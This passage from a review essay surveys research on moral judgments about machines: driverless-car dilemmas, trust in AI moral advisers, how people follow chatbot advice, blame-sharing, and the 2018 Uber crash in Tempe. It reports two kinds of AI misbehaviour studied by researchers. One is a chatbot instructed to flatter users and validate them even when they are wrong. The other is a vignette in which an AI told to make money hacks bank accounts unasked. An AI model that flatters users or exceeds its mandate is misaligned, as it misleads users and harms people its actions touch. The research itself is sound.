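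Participants still thought that cars should minimise deaths when they imagined themselves on board with a family member, but they preferred to own a car that protected its passengers. Economists call this kind of conflict a social dilemma, because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised total deaths, but each buyer has a reason to choose a car that puts its own passengers first.

A government could try to solve the problem by requiring every car to minimise deaths, but participants disliked that too. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out that the rule could increase deaths overall if it kept people in human-driven cars that crash more often. These were stated intentions about a product that hardly anyone could buy, so they suggest the public might react badly to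 the rule but don't reliably predict sales.

Compared with the mine experiments, these surveys show more about how people's own position affects their judgment than about how they view machines. More people might likewise admire a human driver who would swerve off a cliff to save ten strangers than would agree to ride with that driver.

### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2018) put the question to far more people in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors to their website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups should die, in 13 such accidents per session. The accidents varied in nine ways, including the number of people in each group, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. The site collected almost 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233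 countries and territories.

Because the website combined these characteristics at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, so visitors saved the younger group in about three out of four such choices.

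The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their preferences were and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, along with France and some countries under French influence. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the others. The Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men. The clusters describe averages among people who chose to visit a website, many of them young, male and university-educated, so they may not represent whole populations.

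Critics object that the website forced people to discriminate, since a visitor who thought age should not matter still had to pick a group. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray let people answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and most did so for characteristics such as age, sex and status. The forced choices remain useful for ranking preferences, since someone who did not care about age would save old and young equally often over many accidents. But a slight preference, repeated over millions of choices, can look like a demand that cars act on it.

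A car also cannot know who will die or what job a pedestrian has. Awad and colleagues concede that perfect certainty is technologically unrealistic and say they assumed it to keep the experiment manageable. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019) that a real car will rarely face a choice between two certain deaths, but constantly shifts small risks from one person to another. If it keeps further from lorries to protect its passengers, for example, it may have to drive closer to cyclists. No single manoeuvre looks like a moral dilemma, but over millions of journeys such programming choices help determine how many cyclists die for each passenger.

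The most serious objection is that some of these characteristics should never influence a car's decisions. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. Awad and colleagues argue that governments need to know where the public disagrees with them, because a government that gives children no special protection will have to defend that decision when a car kills a child. They do not claim that public preference should override a rule like Germany's. This is a sensible use of the data, but it limits the Moral Machine to showing where public outrage is likely, rather than specifying how cars should behave.

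### Advisers who count lives

An artificial moral adviser leaves the choice to a person, so people might be less concerned about its principles. Myers and Everett (2025) examined this in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, which reports four studies with 2,604 UK participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

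In the first study, 1,008 people read two dilemmas and gave their opinion of each before seeing an adviser's recommendation. Half saw human advisers and half saw AI advisers, who gave the same advice with the same justification. Utilitarian advice appealed to the greater good, while the alternative appealed to the duty not to kill. In some dilemmas, one person's death was the means of saving others, as when someone must smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding people hiding in a cellar. In others, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room full of patients into a room with one person.

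People trusted the AI less than the human, even though both gave identical advice. The gap was small, with a standardised effect of 0.12 in this study and 0.29 in the next, and it remained after Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. Participants were also less willing to rely on the AI in other matters and blamed others more for following its advice. Their trust in the AI still tended to be above the midpoint of the scale.

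Advisers who recommended killing as a means lost trust, while those who accepted a death as a side effect gained some. This partly reflects participants' own opinions, since 70 per cent favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect and only 42 per cent did when it was the means. After accounting for whether participants agreed with the advice, people trusted advisers who refused to sacrifice anyone slightly more than those who recommended the sacrifice in both kinds of case.

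The second study had 1,030 participants and added dilemmas about helping strangers. In one, an engineer must choose between spending a week building houses for charity and looking after her lonely, housebound mother. Advisers who put strangers first lost trust, but only because most participants disagreed with them. Some distrust of advisers who endorsed killing as a means remained after accounting for agreement, and it was stronger towards the human adviser than the AI.

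Neither study found that utilitarian advice reliably reduced trust in AI advisers more than in human ones, although the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* says that people trust artificial advisers less than humans "particularly" when the AI's advice is utilitarian. Both kinds of adviser lost trust when they gave utilitarian advice, and where the losses clearly differed, the human adviser lost more. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore raise an unpopular option that a human adviser would avoid mentioning for fear of seeming callous.

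### The machine people have in mind

Participants in the second study also found utilitarian advice less surprising from an AI than from a human. To test this expectation in reverse, Myers and Everett then described advisers' choices and asked people to guess which adviser was the machine.

In the last study, 377 people read about a gunman who will blow up a building unless an employee called James kills a colleague. One version changed James to Julie, which should not affect the decision. Another raised the number of people he could save from 5 to about 1,000, which might affect it. Four advisers gave advice on these cases. One always recommended the killing, one never did, one changed its advice when the number rose, and one changed it only when James became Julie. After learning that at least one adviser was an AI, 48.5 per cent of participants picked the one that always recommended the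 killing as the most likely to be a machine, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

An earlier version with 189 people had no consistently utilitarian adviser, and participants thought the erratic adviser was the most likely to be an AI. People may therefore have more than one stereotype of machines, and which one comes to mind may depend on the advisers they are comparing. In both versions, participants most trusted the adviser who never recommended killing, ahead of the one who responded to the number of lives. A developer who wanted a popular adviser could design it never to recommend killing, but Myers and Everett warn that advice designed to win trust may be worse advice.

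One proposed reason people don't want machines to make moral decisions is that they expect machines to be utilitarian. That link was not tested directly. It also seems to conflict with the mine experiments, in which people were more forgiving of a robot that sacrificed one person to save many. Both can be true, because someone can excuse a machine for making that choice in an emergency and still not want its guidance on how to live.

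### What language models choose

The machines people now consult on moral questions are mostly language models, which do not fit the stereotype well. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian participants had answered in earlier studies. The scenarios included the trolley problem, removing a patient from a ventilator to save five others, and torturing a criminal to find abducted children. Both models switched between utilitarian and deontological answers depending on the scenario.

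The test covered only two systems, both since replaced by newer models, and the human answers came from one country. Some of the scenarios, such as keeping the money from a lost wallet or lying on a CV, are also poor tests of utilitarianism, because refusing can easily be the better choice for people overall.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gives another reason to doubt the stereotype. The models tested were more altruistic than people in collective action problems, but they also had a stronger bias towards doing nothing. In the mine, an adviser with that bias would tend to leave the switch alone and let the four miners die. These studies don't support the belief that language models in general are more utilitarian than people, though they don't establish how the newest models choose. Someone who discounts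 a chatbot's advice because "it only counts lives" may be correcting for a tendency the chatbot doesn't have.

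## How people rate and follow moral advice from language models

People who read moral advice without knowing who wrote it often rate a language model's advice as highly as a human's, or higher. They rate it lower when they know a model wrote it, but the advice can still change what they decide. Researchers therefore have to test ratings and influence separately.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machine intelligence by whether a questioner could tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues later adapted the idea to ethics. In their moral Turing test, the conversation covers only questions of right and wrong, and the machine passes if the questioner cannot reliably identify it.

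A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than a person. Allen and colleagues therefore also described a comparative version, in which judges see a human's answer and a machine's and say which is morally worse. The machine passes if the judges do not rate its answer as worse more often than the human's.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, put both questions to a representative sample of 299 US adults. Participants first rated moral evaluations without knowing that GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, had written some of them. They rated GPT-4 above the human writers on most qualities, including intelligence and trustworthiness. They then learned that a computer had written some of the passages and tried to identify which. They were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50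 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages because they seemed too good.

The human writers in that study were undergraduates. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared a later model, GPT-4o, with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Participants again did not know the source of the advice, and they rated the model's as more trustworthy and more correct than Appiah's. However, some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have learned from Appiah's answers.

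### What a high rating measures

These ratings show that readers think the advice is good. Showing that a model is morally competent would require, among other things, some agreement on what the right advice is, and experts often disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* illustrates this problem using MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist scored each possible response on four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and said which response was right. The program then derived a rule that reproduced her verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would say.

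A competent adviser should also be consistent, which readers can't check if they see only one answer to each question. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* reports 100 runs of a psychological test on two versions of ChatGPT in 2023. The main score, out of 100, reflects how far someone judges arguments by their moral quality rather than by whether they support that person's own side. GPT-4 averaged 29, which counts as medium, and its score varied considerably between runs. The test captures only one part of moral competence, and both versions are now old, but the result shows that a model can impress readers without doing especially well on a test of its judgment.

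People may also credit a chatbot with moral judgment because of qualities that have little to do with ethics. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, nearly all aged 18 to 23. More than half said they used chatbots for personal advice. Participants imagined asking a chatbot about matters such as abortion or boundaries in a relationship, and then rated chatbots. Those who saw chatbots as more intelligent, more likeable, or more capable of independent, intentional action also tended to see them as better able to tell right from wrong.

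All these links were small, and they may partly reflect general enthusiasm, since people who like chatbots may rate them highly on every scale. Participants did not read or act on any advice, so the survey cannot show whether a likeable chatbot has more influence. It does suggest that a friendly manner could raise a chatbot's moral ratings even if its advice is no better.

### Three ways of asking about the same dilemmas

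Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how much knowing the source of advice matters. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before they ran the main experiment. They used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist published after GPT-4's release, so Appiah's replies could not have been in its training data. They also gave GPT-4 one of his columns as an example so that its style would not give it away.

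In a pilot study, 100 online participants, 69 business students and 17 experts (academics and members of the clergy) judged the advice without knowing who had written it. When they saw one piece of advice at a time, they rated GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. When they saw both together, they chose GPT-4's in 57 per cent of cases. Online participants chose it 59.6 per cent of the time, experts 55.5 per cent and business students 51.3 per cent, but of the three groups, only the online participants showed a statistically significant preference. Only 11 experts made this comparison, so the pilot cannot establish that experts prefer GPT-4's advice. The results do make it less likely that GPT-4 impresses only people who have never thought much about ethics.

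The main experiment had 642 online participants, randomly assigned to three groups. Each person considered five dilemmas, and the percentages below are shares of all the choices each group made.

| What the group saw | Question | Chose the human expert | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whose advice would you prefer to receive? | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which is more useful to the reader? | 53.2% | 46.8% |
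| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which is more useful to the reader? | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The difference between the bottom two rows is the easiest to interpret. Both groups read the same advice and answered the same question, so the difference of about seven percentage points must come from the labels or from chance. Knowing the sources made people less likely to choose GPT-4's advice, but they were still almost evenly divided.

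The much larger difference between the top two rows has two possible causes. People may well have warmed to the AI after seeing how good its advice was, as Meincke and colleagues had expected. The other possible cause is that the groups answered different questions. People who had seen no advice said whom they would like to hear from, while people who had seen it judged which text was more useful. Someone could find GPT-4's reply more useful and still prefer to take a painful family problem to a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of wording may explain some of the difference. They also did not observe anyone changing their mind, because the groups contained different people.

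Meincke and colleagues describe all three percentages in the human expert's column as levels of "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use advice because it comes from an algorithm. The term makes little sense for the 46.3 per cent, because those people did not know the sources. That figure is better understood as the baseline, the share of choices in which people preferred Appiah's advice for its content and style.

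In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had seen the advice were less likely to choose the AI than people who hadn't. These dilemmas were less emotional than the others, and included whether it is all right to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice had been more abstract. People may prefer plain advice when the question is simple, but the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs its own test.

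These results are for GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, imitating Appiah's style. They may not apply to a current chatbot writing in its own style. The participants also had no personal stake, as in the experiments with imaginary machines.

### What a label adds or takes away

The labels in Meincke and colleagues' experiment may have led people to mark the AI down, mark the human expert up, or both. Participants also rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7, and these ratings suggest that the human label mattered at least as much as the AI label. In the researchers' statistical model, Appiah's average rating was about 5.2 with the sources shown and 4.9 with them hidden. GPT-4's was about 4.9 with the sources shown and just over 5.0 with them hidden, a difference that could be due to chance.

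*Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger version of the same pattern in how people judge bad arguments. In the experiment, 505 US participants rated how logical comments on news articles were, using a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it is traditional. Everyone read the same comments, but some participants saw them labelled as written by a human, some saw them labelled as written by an AI, and some saw no label. Fallacious comments scored 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same whatever the label.

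The human label apparently made people less critical, while the AI label made almost no difference. Participants also spent less time on the comments when they thought a human had written them, alone or with an AI's help. The comments were not moral advice, so the result may not apply to it. Still, we shouldn't assume that readers who favour a human adviser are being careful. In the invented hospital, a weak argument for giving the man the bed might get less scrutiny if it came from a colleague than if it came from the software.

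### Advice that changes decisions

To measure influence, researchers have to compare people's decisions with and without the advice, or after opposite advice. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports such a comparison, made soon after ChatGPT's release. When the researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, it gave contradictory answers. They then showed people advice for or against the sacrifice before asking for their own judgment. People's judgments shifted toward the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had affected them.

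This makes the chatbot's inconsistency more worrying. Each user sees one confident answer and cannot know that someone else got the opposite one. The advice can also change when a company replaces the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Two dilemmas are too few to show that newer models are more utilitarian in general, but if the change extended to other questions, many people could receive different moral guidance without any announcement.

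*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice affected their decisions about as much as an expert's did, though it had little effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who worried more about making a wrong decision were more easily influenced by either source. People's trust in AI was not related to how much the advice influenced them.

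### Three months with a robot adviser

Most of these experiments involve a single brief encounter with a machine. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, instead studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months. The adviser helped them gather intelligence and check targets in command-and-control simulations that were part of a course. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot adviser and 21 to a human one.

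At the end, the cadets had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in a fictional war. Of their five options, one would save all the civilians but result in about 6 million soldiers' deaths, another would save all the soldiers but result in about 4 million civilian deaths, and the other three were compromises. Each cadet chose an option, received a written recommendation from the adviser to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet chose a third time.

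After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, about half the cadets in each group changed their choice (20 of 41 with a robot and 10 of 21 with a human). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again when the adviser reversed its advice. The reasons they gave also changed. Among the cadets with a robot, the share who argued from the number of lives saved fell from 49 to 22 per cent after the reversal, while the share who appealed to protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 per cent.

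The study by Tossell and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that robots can influence moral judgments as effectively as humans. With 21 people in one group and 41 in the other, it might easily have missed a difference of 25 percentage points, in either direction, between how persuasive the robot and the human were.

The study also had no group that answered three times without advice. Some people may change their answer just because they are asked again, especially if they suspect that the researchers want them to reconsider. Everyone received the two recommendations in the same order. Most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, and the final recommendation pushed them back towards that view. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the final advice from a return to their original opinion.

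The researchers' own figures count against their claim that nearly half of the 30 cadets who changed after the initial advice "integrated" it into a lasting new position. About 20 of the 62 cadets made a final choice that differed from their first, and all but one of them had moved towards protecting civilians, as the latest advice recommended. The cadets had also only just read that advice, so their final choice shows little about how long the effect lasts.

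Some cadets said they did not accept a machine as a moral authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another thought the robot probably had good information behind its suggestion but did not fully trust its moral reasoning. None of the cadets with a human adviser questioned whether the adviser was capable of moral judgment, although one called him an idiot. But only 8 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser mentioned trust or distrust after the initial advice.

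Tossell and colleagues do not report how many of the cadets who expressed distrust of the robot changed their choice, and at least one refused to change theirs, so we cannot conclude that most cadets distrusted the robot and followed it anyway. Very few cadets with either adviser said they were just doing what it recommended. Those who followed the advice usually gave the argument behind it as their own reason, for example that their new choice meant the fewest deaths.

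### Verdicts that fit what people already believe

The cadets' return to protecting civilians suggests that advice may work better when it agrees with people's existing views. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, examined this in three experiments with 804 English speakers, most of them left-leaning. Participants read about an AI system that looked for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and bank managers. In one story, the system reported that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples, a finding that would suit liberal readers. In another, it reported that a judge was unusually likely to rule against companies in pollution cases, which would suit conservatives.

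People were more willing to act on the AI's finding, for instance by supporting an investigation, when it fitted their politics. In the last experiment, stronger supporters of gay rights or environmental protection were less willing to act on findings that suited conservatives, even after Liu and Moore controlled for general attitudes toward AI. The effects on trust and perceived fairness were similar but less consistent.

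People may sometimes have good reasons to favour findings that match their beliefs, and Liu and Moore accept that doing so is not always a bias. For example, accusing a manager of turning away gay couples and accusing a judge of often siding with polluters' victims are not equally serious. The system was also a simple pattern detector that, unlike a chatbot, gave no arguments. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an AI could settle moral disputes by being accepted as neutral, since each side may accept its findings mainly when it likes them.

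### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

A chatbot that always agrees with its user avoids this kind of resistance. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that talking to a flattering chatbot about a quarrel made people less willing to repair the relationship. Legislators are considering one proposed remedy, an on-screen warning.

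Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warning labels on 2,610 people. Participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable. One group saw no label. A second read a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth read both statements and a further warning that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

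The plain AI label had no detectable effect, perhaps because everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. But in Meincke and colleagues' experiment, people learned something new from the labels, which also contrasted the AI with a human expert.

Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less likely to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right, and did not make them more willing to apologise or make amends. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no label. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which a warning does not change. People may also believe that flattery works on others but not on themselves.

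The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The warnings had a small effect on trust in the chatbot's morals, reducing it by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. They reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09, which could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and a reduction of that size in people's belief that they were right remains possible. For the warning that mentioned harm, the results rule out a benefit of that size to people's willingness to make amends. The experiment provides good evidence that any benefit from such warnings is small, but weaker evidence that they have no benefit.

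### Trusting an adviser and following its advice

Several of these studies measured trust and influence on different people or in different ways, so any gap between the two is hard to judge. *Dissociated responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024), which Liu and Moore cite, compared them more directly. AI and human legal advisers were equally persuasive, but people approved of and trusted the human advisers more. Together with Ikeda's finding that trust in AI did not predict influence, this suggests that machines can change people's moral judgments without first gaining their trust. Myers and Everett found that people trusted an AI less than a human who gave identical advice, but this does not show that the AI's advice would have less effect.

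Trust can still matter, though. In Liu and Moore's experiments, people who trusted the AI's finding more were also more willing to act on it, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.46. Trust may have mattered more there because their pattern detector gave a finding without reasons, so people could accept it only if they trusted the system. A language model usually gives reasons, which people can judge for themselves. If the software in the invented hospital reported that the man's condition had been stable since the doctor promised him the bed, the doctor could check his chart and change her mind without trusting the software.

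The cadets' choices followed opposite recommendations within minutes, and in Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's experiment, people were swayed by whichever of two contradictory answers they read. Being persuaded by a good reason isn't a failure of judgment, but a model can produce plausible reasons for either side, so someone who weighs only the reason they are given may adopt whichever side the model recommends.

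People who make the final moral decision with software's advice may not know how much it influences them. Doctors might sincerely tell their hospital that they are sceptical of the software and make up their own minds, even if its recommendations sway them. To measure that influence, the hospital would have to give some doctors the same cases without the recommendations and compare their choices.

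## Who is blamed when a person and a machine decide together

If the man in the invented hospital dies after a doctor follows the software's recommendation, his family could blame the doctor, the hospital, the company that made the software, or the software itself. Experiments suggest that people tend to blame a machine less when it shared control of the decision with a human.

### The steps that lead to blame

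Bertram Malle, one of the psychologists behind the mine experiments, worked with other colleagues to develop a path model of blame, which describes blame as the result of a series of questions. Someone notices that something bad has happened and asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent meant to. If it was intentional, blame depends on the agent's reasons, so a surgeon who cuts a patient open is not blamed like an attacker with a knife. If it was unintentional, blame depends on whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and was able to.

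The doctor did not intend the man's death, so her blame would depend on duty and ability. She probably had a duty to check the recommendation. Whether she could have prevented the death depends on how much time she had and whether her screen showed that he was getting worse.

The model is harder to apply to the software. The software's recommendation helped cause the death, but it is unclear whether software can intend anything or have a duty. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that computer systems lack moral agency and so cannot bear moral blame. Even the question of whether the software could have done better soon becomes a question about what its developers built.

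People also have difficulty dividing fault between humans and machines. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. One participant gave an AI part of the fault for revealing confidential information, but reduced its share because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

The experiment also tested the path model on the humans and companies in each story. Participants said whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it, and then divided the fault. When two parties had caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of the other factors (duty and ability to prevent the harm) received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. Parties with identical factors received similar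 shares only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after shuffling. The model therefore predicts who gets more fault better than it predicts how much each party gets.

### When a driver and a car both fail

Cars that share control with a driver provide a simple test of how people divide blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, either of which could be a human or a machine. In one story from an earlier version, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a man called Hank is approaching a pedestrian when his brakes fail. Hank could change lanes, and the car's software could override him, but neither acts and the pedestrian dies.

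When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, as in Hank's case, people blamed the human more than the machine. The difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies, which combined ratings of blame and causal responsibility.

Most of this difference arose because people judged the machine more leniently when a human was also involved. In the second study, the machine scored 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 when it was the main driver with a human as backup, and 48.5 when it was the backup. The software had failed to avoid the pedestrian in every case.

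The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. It fell to about 11 points when participants read realistic news articles, and to 2.6 when the researchers repeated that study with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad, Levine and colleagues fear that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when both drivers fail, and suggest that safety regulation may have to make up for this leniency. A 2.6-point difference is weak support for a prediction about juries, although lawyers and the press could widen it.

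*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to contradict these results. In its two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. But each story had only one driver, so participants could not divide blame between a human and a machine. The two sets of results are compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it drives alone and more leniently when a human could also have prevented the crash.

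Franklin and colleagues found that participants expected mistakes more from machines than from humans, which is evidence against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. People may still hold machines to a higher standard, but the studies did not test this directly. The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more than the type of driver did. In the second study, average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 for simple situations and 47 for complex ones.

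### When the machine chooses how to reach a goal

In the car stories, the human's mistake was failing to drive well or to intervene. With newer AI systems, a person may only set a goal and leave the machine to decide how to reach it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who told an AI to make money. The AI did so by hacking bank accounts, which the user had not requested. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

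Further experiments varied who chose the method, and reversed the roles so that an AI instructed a human. The table shows the average blame for each.

| What the human or AI did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money by hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Carried out the instruction to hack | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Told the other only to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack in order to make money | 93.9 | 73.8 |

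People blamed whoever chose the crime more than whoever set a harmless goal. In every row, they also blamed a human at least 20 points more than an AI for doing the same thing. The AI therefore scored high in the first experiment because it chose the method, and its score does not show that people generally prefer to blame machines.

The user who set a harmless goal still received a lot of blame, but the amount depended on how Carro and Lagnado described the AI. When they described it as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, even though the user had done the same thing. Someone defending or prosecuting an overseer might therefore gain from how they describe the machine.

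### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little power to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

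*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, the crash of Air France flight 447 and the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In aviation, certification can contribute to the problem because investigators may find no malfunction in an autopilot that behaved as its certification allows, and so blame the pilot.

Blame falls on the nearest person partly for practical reasons. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that observers can easily see an operator's failure to intervene, and that the operator is often the easiest person to sue. Hindsight makes this worse. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) note in *Who is responsible?* that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. For example, a recommendation that looked reasonable at the time may look obviously wrong after the patient has died.

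The car experiments only partly fit Elish's account. They show that people can blame a human more than a machine when both fail, but the humans in those stories could have prevented the deaths. To test the moral crumple zone, researchers would have to vary how much control the human had and check whether people blamed the human less when the human could do very little.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself while an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel as a human on the loop, there to watch and take over if necessary.

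The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system classified her as several objects in turn. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking specifications. Uber had also designed the system to rely on the operator for hard braking when an impact could be softened but not avoided.

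Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. DeepLearning.AI's *Blind Spot* reports that the system gave an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, so the alert could hardly have helped her.

Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. But according to Fox News, her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging app that Uber employees used, while a television programme played on her own phone.

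The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of safeguards against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Other factors it cited were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not adequately supervise automated vehicle testing.

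Uber had removed safeguards that could have compensated for an inattentive operator. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, as Fortune reported. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

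Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and did not charge Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

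The NTSB does not assign blame, so its "probable cause" is not a verdict against Vasquez, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. But she had a duty to watch the road, and she could probably have prevented the death or reduced the harm by doing so. Under the path model, that duty and that ability are enough for some blame.

But Uber also had a duty to manage the risk. It could have kept a second operator, left the Volvo's emergency braking on or checked whether its operators were watching the road. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the Tempe crash, even if the operator was also at fault, because the criminal penalty fell on one person for a failure that a company had made more likely.

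### Whether anyone is responsible

Some philosophers think that autonomous machines can cause harms for which nobody is responsible, a problem they call the responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee. If a machine learns from data and acts by itself, its developers may be unable to predict a particular mistake and its operator may be unable to stop it. The machine cannot be responsible either if it is not a moral agent.

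The philosopher Fabio Tollon, whose argument Stedtler and Leventi summarise, replies that AI does not erode our ability to attribute any of three kinds of responsibility. These concern whether an action reflects something about the agent, whether we can ask the agent to justify it, and whether we can hold the agent to account for it. People can treat a machine as an object to manage, without resenting it, and still ask these questions about those who built or deployed it.

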